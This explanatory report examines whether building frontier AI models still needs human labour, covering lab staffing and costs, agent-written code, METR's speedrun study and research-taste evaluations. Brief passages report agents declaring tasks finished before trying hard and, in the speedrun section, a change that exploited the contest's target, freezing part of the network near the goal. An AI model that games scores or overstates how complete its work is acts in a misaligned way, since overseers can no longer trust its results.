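# Whether building frontier AI models still needs human labour, and what that means for the speed of progress

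## How a frontier model is built and who does the work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and a few others in the United States and China compete with them. People in the field call these companies laboratories, though they are now large businesses.

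Until a few years ago, people did all of the work. They now share it with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Agents already do a large share of the programming. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). What the remaining people are needed for, and whether an AI system could build the next model without them, depends a lot on which part of the work one considers.

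### From first experiments to release

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). Every stage involves both kinds of work.

Research comes first, long before the training run that produces the finished model. Researchers on the laboratory's staff look for changes that would make training cheaper or the model better, such as a different network design or another way of rewarding good answers. Testing every idea at full size would cost far too much, so they test ideas on small models and keep the ones that still help as the models get larger.

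All of this work uses compute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes as the specialised chips, data centres and power needed to train AI models and run them for customers. Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. The other 90% was experimental compute, used for runs that did not directly shape any public model. Through such experiments, laboratories gain algorithmic efficiency, which means they need less training compute for the same capability. By one measure in the paper, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

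Laboratory staff collect enormous amounts of text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide on the mix. They also use existing models to generate some of the data. But a good part of the data that matters for later training is expert data from outside the company. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and other skilled people, mostly contractors, write example answers, grade the AI's attempts and draw up marking schemes. Other suppliers build RL environments, which are simulated tasks with a way of scoring attempts, for reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries things and the successful attempts get reinforced).

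Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses broad data. The model predicts what comes next in the collected text, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make its predictions slightly better. This process is automated, but engineers prepare the run and keep it going. They write the software that spreads the calculation over thousands of chips, watch for hardware faults and numerical problems, and decide when to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

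After pre-training, a model is good at continuing a text but not very good at doing what a user asks. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model with demonstrations, feedback and reinforcement learning (RL). Most of the expert data and RL environments are used in these stages. Laboratory researchers design the stages and the rewards, and contractors supply much of the human judgement that the rewards are based on.

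Staff test the model both during and after training. They run it through benchmarks, try to get past its safeguards, and check whether it could help somebody mount a cyberattack or make a weapon. Outside evaluators also test it, including METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Managers then decide whether to release the model and to whom, and product engineers, lawyers and sales staff take over.

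All this depends on a physical industry. Chip engineers design the processors, factory workers and technicians make them, and electricians, pipefitters and other building workers construct the data centres and connect them to power. Few of these people work for the laboratories, although Google designs some of its own chips, but the laboratories pay for this labour indirectly. According to Mint, Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, with about half due by 2030.

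### How many people, and what they cost

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which takes the figures from the company's registration statement for its stock-market listing. Its headcount multiplied by about 2.7 each year. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees when it planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean hiring about 12 people a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

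Laboratories were already growing this quickly early in the boom, when The Information reported that Anthropic had gone from 85 people to 300 within a year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770 in less than a year. For 2023–2025, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of around 2 to 3 a year. Google DeepMind, which is older, seems to grow more slowly. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts its growth at a factor of 1.4 a year, compared with 2 for OpenAI and 2.4 for Anthropic.

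These numbers are a rather poor guide to how many people it takes to build a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, tries to count full-time permanent staff, which leaves out part-time data contractors. It also warns that its DeepMind count may omit support roles that its OpenAI count includes. A growing share of hiring is also for jobs unrelated to building models. In an analysis of job adverts, Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. So a laboratory could triple its headcount without tripling its research staff. Cunningham and colleagues would like the laboratories to publish a split between researchers, engineers and everyone else, which would show how many of their staff build models.

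The most commonly quoted figure for labour's share of costs comes from Cottier and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that researcher salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. That estimate predates coding agents and most of the recent growth in compute. Epoch AI has more recent figures from the 2025 accounts of two Chinese developers that went public. MiniMax spent $48 million of its $314 million (15%) on staff in the first three quarters, and Z.ai spent $72 million of its $312 million (23%) in the first half. These shares can't be compared directly with the earlier estimate, because the totals include the cost of serving customers. If only staff and research compute are counted, the staff shares rise to about 25% and 28%. These still overstate the share spent on researchers, since the staff costs cover all employees. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion of its $9.7 billion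 in 2025 on staff and all other non-compute costs combined, which gives only an upper limit for staff.

Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than its headcount, which could keep shrinking the human share of its costs, but staff pay is still a large expense. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has $23.7 billion in share awards still to book as an expense, over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that would be about $11 billion a year, more than a quarter of the current annual rate of compute spending. Much of that sum reflects the steep rise in Anthropic's valuation, but awards this large still suggest that the company does not yet regard its people as optional.

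### The claim in dispute

Some people argue that even very capable AI will need large human teams and months of work to train a successor, because the work is so varied. An AI system that programmed better than anyone alive would still have to obtain data, interpret ambiguous experimental results, keep a very large training run going, and find space and power for the chips.

The other side holds that AI could do the work quickly without people. Anthropic describes a future in which AI systems build their successors, the supply of compute sets the pace, and people move into oversight. It reasons that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes incrementally, from scaling up a system, finding what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are already good at that. The company doesn't treat this future as inevitable, and it thinks the evidence for now points to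 a milder one, where AI does most of the development and people still set directions and judge results. But it is clearly aiming for more automation than that. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, as the company's core business plan. Yet Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in 21 months.

The speed of AI progress doesn't depend only on whether people are still needed. A laboratory with no people might still wait months for a training run to finish, while one with thousands of people, each directing many agents, might move far faster than any does today. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, because new ideas may get harder to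 find, or another input, such as compute or data, may limit progress even after AI has taken over the research.

### Three senses of "necessary"

People who say that human labour will stay necessary can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that AI cannot do the task. Recent evidence suggests this is still true of much office and research work. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the two that lead its own capability ranking, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it sets for an employee, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch analyses the AI industry and doesn't train frontier models, so this is only indirect evidence about work inside a laboratory.

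Or they may mean that AI can do the task, but people are cheaper or still improve the result. An agent that can do an engineer's work isn't worth using if its compute costs more than the engineer earns. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count research as automatable only when AI makes improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at an equal cost. A person working with AI can also get further than the AI does alone, and most laboratory staff work roughly this way today.

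Finally, people may keep doing a task that AI could do because a company prefers it or a law requires it. Cunningham and colleagues mention regulation and slow adoption as reasons firms might still employ human researchers after AI has matched them. Removing this need for people takes a change of policy rather than a better model, and one laboratory or country can make that change while others hold back.

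The three are hard to tell apart from outside. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, but Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Perhaps the automated reviewer misses too much, in which case better models would clear the bottleneck. Or perhaps the company wants a person to be responsible for each change, in which case better models might not help.

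### Adequacy and parity

The blog Planned Obsolescence suggests measuring how much a sector depends on people by how far its output would fall without them. In farming the fall would be 100%, as it always has been, because tractors need people to run them. Removing the machines instead would probably cut farm output by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

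Adequacy is the point at which AI systems could make some progress without people, however slowly and clumsily. Parity is the point at which a laboratory would progress about as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Past that point, removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people would. Supremacy is the later stage at which output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached that stage, since a human partner can add nothing to a modern chess program.

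Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year. Without its AI systems it would make 40, and without its people 10. It has reached adequacy, because 10 is more than nothing, but it is well short of parity. Now suppose the AI systems improve until they could make 40 units alone and, for simplicity, the other two figures stay the same. The laboratory has reached parity, because its people and its AI systems would each make 40 units without the other, but losing the people would still reduce its progress by 60%. People can therefore still matter at parity. The blogger's own definition of fully automated AI research is stricter, requiring that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%.

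The milestones also distinguish senses of "necessary". Once a field reaches adequacy, AI systems can somehow complete every task in it, so human labour is no longer strictly indispensable. Between adequacy and supremacy, people stay because they improve the result. After supremacy, they stay only if someone chooses to keep them or the law requires it.

The blogger at Planned Obsolescence guesses that AI research has probably not reached adequacy. If agents had to run a laboratory with no people, they would likely get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. The blogger isn't sure, and can imagine tens of thousands of agents writing dreadful code and still pushing the frontier forward a little over some years. The forecast is adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within one more year, because parity would in effect turn thousands of researchers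 into millions. Chips, factories and power plants have their own three milestones, which the blogger expects later, as AI spreads to enough sites and somebody builds enough robots.

No company is likely to test whether AI agents could take over its research, because it has no reason to hand the work to agents that could only just manage it. Agents may well reach that level without anyone noticing. Estimates of whether they have reached it must therefore rely on indirect evidence, starting with which tasks staff have already handed over.

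## The coding and experiments that AI agents now do

Until early 2025, AI models at Anthropic mostly suggested snippets of code, and engineers copied them into their own editors. Agents now run the code themselves, read the errors and try again, sometimes for hours, and they can pass parts of the job to other agents. Most of the work staff have handed over is execution, where somebody has already set the goal and the agent works out how to reach it.

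### From a request to a result

Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster, but did not suggest a method. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, and found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

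For an ordinary code change, a person describes the goal, and the agent reads the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and revises until they pass. The person can correct the agent or take over partway through, and someone may review the change before it is merged.

A research agent runs experiments where an engineering agent would run tests. It edits the training code, launches a run, compares the score with the best so far, and keeps or drops the change. Scores vary by chance, so a single good run is weak evidence that a change helped. When METR (2026) set agents to work on a training problem, it told them to explore ideas with a few runs each and to confirm the promising ones with eight. METR's software also had to prompt the agents to continue, because they often declared the job finished before trying very hard. People chose the problem, the scoring method and the budget, and checked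 afterwards whether the gains were real.

### Anthropic's figures

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% is probably a slight undercount, because Anthropic's attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining code is auto-generated. But the share doesn't measure how much work people put in. Code counts as Claude's even if an engineer spent a morning explaining the change and rejected two earlier attempts.

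The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb when Claude started running code. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. People also ask for more code when getting it takes almost no effort. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without Claude it probably would not have been done.

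Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced around 4 times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases in such an estimate. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, question granularity and framing of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The March sample is reasonably large, but the calibration problem remains. A large reported speed-up also doesn't imply that the model could do the job alone. In a separate Anthropic survey that METR cites, only 4 of 18 respondents thought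 Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of improvements to the software around it.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude is plainly better than people at this test, but the speed-up depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, and there is presumably far less in code that a laboratory's engineers have spent years improving. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up.

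The most ambitious example is a project on weak-to-strong supervision, which asks whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, according to *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026). The copies proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

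The agents put in 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112. The costs may have been closer. The agents used roughly $18,000 of compute, and 112 hours of human work would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, METR's assumed wage for a junior AI researcher, leaving out any compute the people used. So the agents got much further for similar money, at least on this problem. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents could use the score to see whether each attempt helped and then try again, though many research questions don't have such a score.

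### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives figures from a second laboratory. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, with a workday counted as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures measure how long the agents ran and how much computation they used, so an agent that spends 24 hours on a dead end still adds three workdays to the total.

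OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under people's direction and can finish clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to keep a skilled person busy for a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the tasks and can give a good deal of help along the way. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so tasks of several days probably need even more. Success rates generally rose between January and July, although an AI classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

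The company sorted its agents' output by type of research activity. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and the monitoring of runs have also increased notably, while high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the output. Some human work has disappeared. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with a broken experiment, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding its sessions.

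The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August. This isn't clear evidence that the agents caused the increase, because OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot.

### The share of work that Claude leads

Lines of code and hours of runtime both measure activity, so Anthropic has also tried to measure whether people or AI run each piece of work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

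In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and people still closely directed around two-thirds of it. None was at AL5, where Claude would identify a problem, then devise, develop, test and deploy a solution without anyone's involvement. Claude was already writing the great majority of the company's code, so the share of code it writes is a poor guide to how often it leads a task. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee.

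The index is a prototype, and Mint reports that Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records. These records presumably capture some kinds of work better than others, and distinguishing close direction from supervision takes judgement. A month after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) gave the same figure, so Anthropic had apparently not published a newer one. Even if the true numbers are some way off, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking.

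### Outside estimates of the speed-up

The laboratories measured all of this themselves. METR is the main outside source, and its best-known trial, in 2025, found instead that AI models from early that year slowed experienced developers by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Those models were far weaker than today's agents, so the trial doesn't show how much agents help now. But it is a good reason to distrust the intuition that AI must be saving time, and Anthropic itself notes METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

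In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of their own gains from AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These estimates are self-reported, so they share the weakness of Anthropic's poll, but they are at most half as large. Anthropic's researchers may get more out of AI than most technical workers, since they have early access to the best models.

Thomas Kwa of METR instead started from the amount of code. In July he argued that, under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled the productivity of its individual researchers, according to METR's summary. The gain is much smaller than the rise in code because the additional code tends to be worth less than the code people would have written anyway. A two- to fourfold gain therefore seems a fair guess for an Anthropic researcher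 in the spring of 2026, but no experiment supports it.

Staff estimates have since gone much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR, which studied the company with inside access between August and October, estimated that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, and a researcher's personal speed-up needn't carry over to the whole laboratory, but much of a 12-fold speed-up would have to be lost to leave only 1.9. Outsiders can't easily check either number. Anthropic could censor non-public information in METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

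### Agents against people on the NanoGPT speedrun

Better evidence on what agents can do by themselves comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a set level of error in predicting text that the model hasn't seen, but they can change nearly everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes over 82 successive records. METR (2026) describes the task as a small-scale version of pre-training. The contest is useful for measuring agents because people have already worked hard on the problem and left a public history of what they did.

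METR used it to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. Below that budget the agent gets further, and above it the person does.

METR first had to estimate what progress costs when people make it. Two prolific contributors said they had spent around 140 hours on six of their records, which added up to a 9.8% improvement. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. An AI judge then estimated the effort behind all the records, and METR raised the judge's estimates by 58% because they were too low for those six. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

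Six AI models then worked on the problem alone, starting from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and experiments, with 32 chips available throughout. METR re-ran the solutions to separate real gains from luck. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. GPT-5.5 had gained about 1%, an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, a horizon of $3,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a gain of about 4%.

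The speedrun's maintainer thought roughly 70% of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to merge. He liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 had found by timing the steps in its training logs, and described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". Some changes exploited the contest's target. One froze part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the goal, which helps in the contest but is too brittle to be useful elsewhere.

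METR's dollar figures are uncertain because they depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, the horizons would fall to $160 for GPT-5.5 and $120 for Opus 4.8. If they needed $10,000, the horizons would be $9,400 and $14,400. The agents also used their chips wastefully, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, though METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would have greatly raised the maximum speed-up. METR's conclusion that the agents made only a small difference seems sound for these models. They achieved about as much as one or two human contributions, in a contest that had taken an estimated 1,650 hours of human work.

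The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study didn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study also didn't include people working with agents, so it provides little evidence about how much agents speed people up, but it is evidence against the idea that agents could already replace them.

### The apple-picking model

Agents have made one piece of training code 52 times faster and another only 1.5% faster. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which Cunningham and Shetty (2026) of METR published a few months before the speedrun study, offers a simple explanation for the difference. It compares the improvements still to be found to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them but picks slowly, while an agent picks faster and more cheaply but can only reach up to a certain height.

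In the model, λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. No amount of spending on agents changes the second term.

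Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with r_A at 1 and r_H at 0.1 for each $1,000 spent. With $3,000, agents pick 57% of the apples, while people pick 26%. Another $3,000 spent on agents adds less than 3 percentage points, because few apples within their reach remain. With $12,000, agents have still picked only 60%, while people have picked 70%. Agents and people pick the same share at about $9,200, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. The best plan is to spend the first $2,600 on agents and the rest on people.

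The model explains the puzzle quite well. Anthropic's test starts from code with many easy improvements left to make, while the speedrun starts from code that dozens of contributors, some of them using AI, have already improved. The model also explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty estimate an agent's contribution to a well-studied problem, as of March 2026, at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, so the calibration is loose. On either estimate, a second run adds little until a better AI model is available.

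The improvements that people and agents have found on the speedrun fit this pattern. AI systems contributed two patches, with gains of about 1.2% and 0.9%. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls, and the other combined two operations on the chip. A person invented Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights, which cut training time by 21% and has since been adopted by developers of much larger models. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on a small training program of his. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, for an improvement of 11%. Karpathy hadn't found those changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

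If the model is right, each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress that then stalls, and people carry on at their old rate from a better starting point. Most other models of AI research predict a lasting acceleration. In practice the bursts would merge, because companies often release new AI models and each human discovery gives agents new things to tune.

The stall may also be less sharp than the picture of a fixed height suggests. In METR's later runs, the newer models kept improving as budgets rose into the thousands of dollars, though returns diminished steeply, with each doubling of the budget bringing a roughly constant gain. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model also leaves out people who use agents as tools. The model also allows the agents' reach to grow until it covers the whole tree.

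### The execution work that still takes people

Agents can now write code to a clear specification, track down many bugs, reproduce published results and tune a small model against a fixed score. People are needed mainly to set these tasks and check the outcomes. The rest of the execution work is harder to hand over. Diario Popular reports that METR studied Anthropic from the inside and found that researchers use the models mainly as assistants and that development doesn't yet depend on fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that such work could soon matter more.

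A growing part of the human work is running the agents. By August 2026 the interactive agents at Anthropic were working 6 times as many hours as the employees directing them, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which draws on an internal study. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Some of that may be because people leave sessions open while they do something else. But setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything the sessions produced could take more than half the working week.

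People still need to notice when an agent has gone wrong on a long task, and to check that a gain on a short one is real. Better models should reduce both kinds of work, as they have already done for simpler tasks. Experiments that are slow and expensive to judge may need people for longer. On the speedrun, where a training run takes less than two minutes, GPT-5.5 could produce about 650 variants. But as METR points out, a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it can tell whether a change to frontier pre-training helps, so an agent can't try hundreds of them. Some of these tests can be done on small models instead, but somebody has to decide which results to trust at full size. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to have a harder time with pre-training than with tasks like finding better prompts, where an attempt costs almost nothing.

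People also turn loosely defined questions into tasks that agents can work on. Before the agents could start on weak-to-strong supervision, someone had to decide that the question was worth asking and find a way to score the answers. That takes research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, ideas and results are worth pursuing.

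## Choosing research directions and judging results

Anthropic says people are still better than AI at research taste, at least for now. In a typical session with its coding agent, people similarly make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. It is hard to say how long people will keep this advantage, partly because "taste" covers several different tasks, and agents are much worse at some of them than at others.

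### What research taste consists of

Somebody has to choose which problems to work on, and while most of these choices are small, a few commit a laboratory to a new kind of model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Tülu 3, gives two examples in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*: the decision to train GPT-3, and the decision to scale up reinforcement learning that led to OpenAI's o1. He doubts that anyone would have made either decision by trying to raise a benchmark score.

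A researcher then has to turn the problem into a programme of experiments, deciding which hypothesis to test first, what data and baseline to use, and how many times to repeat each run. The researcher also has to judge which results to trust, since an apparent gain may be due to luck or a bug, or may disappear in a larger model. If the results are disappointing, they have to decide whether to abandon the approach. Persisting too long wastes compute, but a researcher who stops after one weak experiment may abandon a good idea.

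Finally, someone has to combine many separate changes into one model. Lambert describes post-training as a messy process of training many checkpoints (saved copies of the model) a bit at a time, and sometimes merging them, to add new abilities without losing old ones. His team found that a small dataset meant to teach Tülu 3 to follow instructions also improved its maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doesn't think optimising a score would have led to it.

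### Lambert's argument

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to developing new ones. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because friction will offset much of the gain. Two of his reasons concern research taste.

The first is that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting text. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many numbers at once, which Lambert considers a very different skill. He thinks more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at anything else. AutoML, an earlier form of automation that searched for better network designs and settings, caused a lot of excitement during his PhD, between 2017 and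 2022, but it never changed his job.

His second reason is that adding agents brings diminishing returns. Copies of similar models draw on the same range of ideas, so the thousandth agent mostly repeats what others have tried. People also have to come up with tasks for the agents. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from running three or four of them, that only some people get more out of 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. He expects AI models that manage other agents to run into the same problem soon. He argues that the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments will eventually limit progress.

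If Lambert is right about narrowness, people will still be needed because AI can't do part of the job. The shortage of tasks is a weaker reason to need people, since it disappears if agents can find useful things to try by themselves.

### Tests of choosing what to do next

Anthropic has tested one small part of research taste, choosing the next step. It reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model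 in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

These numbers don't show that the models have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly. Similarly, even a mediocre chess program would often find a better move in positions where a grandmaster blundered. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

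If the 64% and 20% figures both hold for the same model, and researchers make weak and strong moves equally often, the model would beat the person 42% of the time overall. For the model to reach 50%, more than two-thirds of the researchers' moves would have to be weak.

Anthropic says the comparison isn't like for like and uses the test mainly to compare one model with another, for which it is more useful. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. One weakness is that the judge had information about where the person's choice had led but could only predict where the model's would have led. A person had also already chosen the problem in every case.

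Choosing between whole projects is a bigger decision. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals that Claude had written, and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were fairly consistent. The team estimates that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed in 60%, a little over a third of the way from guessing (50%) to human agreement. Nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have turned out better, so a model could score lower for choosing the better proposal.

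Coming up with proposals seems harder still. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the published ideas. They generally chose the right tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. This test also rewards resemblance to human researchers, so an unusual proposal could score poorly even if it were better than anything published that year.

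How good an idea sounds is a poor guide to how well it will work. *rTaste* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI's advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. Models that judge the soundness of proposals are also strongly biased towards approving them, so a laboratory can't simply generate a thousand ideas and have another copy of the model pick the best ones.

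### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole projects, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to review the agent's work. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

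They did it for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to build an alarm that warns users when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credits for experiments.

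The agents handled the engineering almost without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers without hesitation, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

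Most of the problems were errors of judgement. The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when they failed these weak tests. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after about five. In the other project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no alarm of the intended kind was possible, an inference the reviewer called "a huge leap".

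The agents' own automated reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, though both finished with more than half of their running budget unused.

To check whether the agent software was to blame, the team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. This agent did find a realistic dataset, a clear improvement. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and its experiments were again too small to support a new result.

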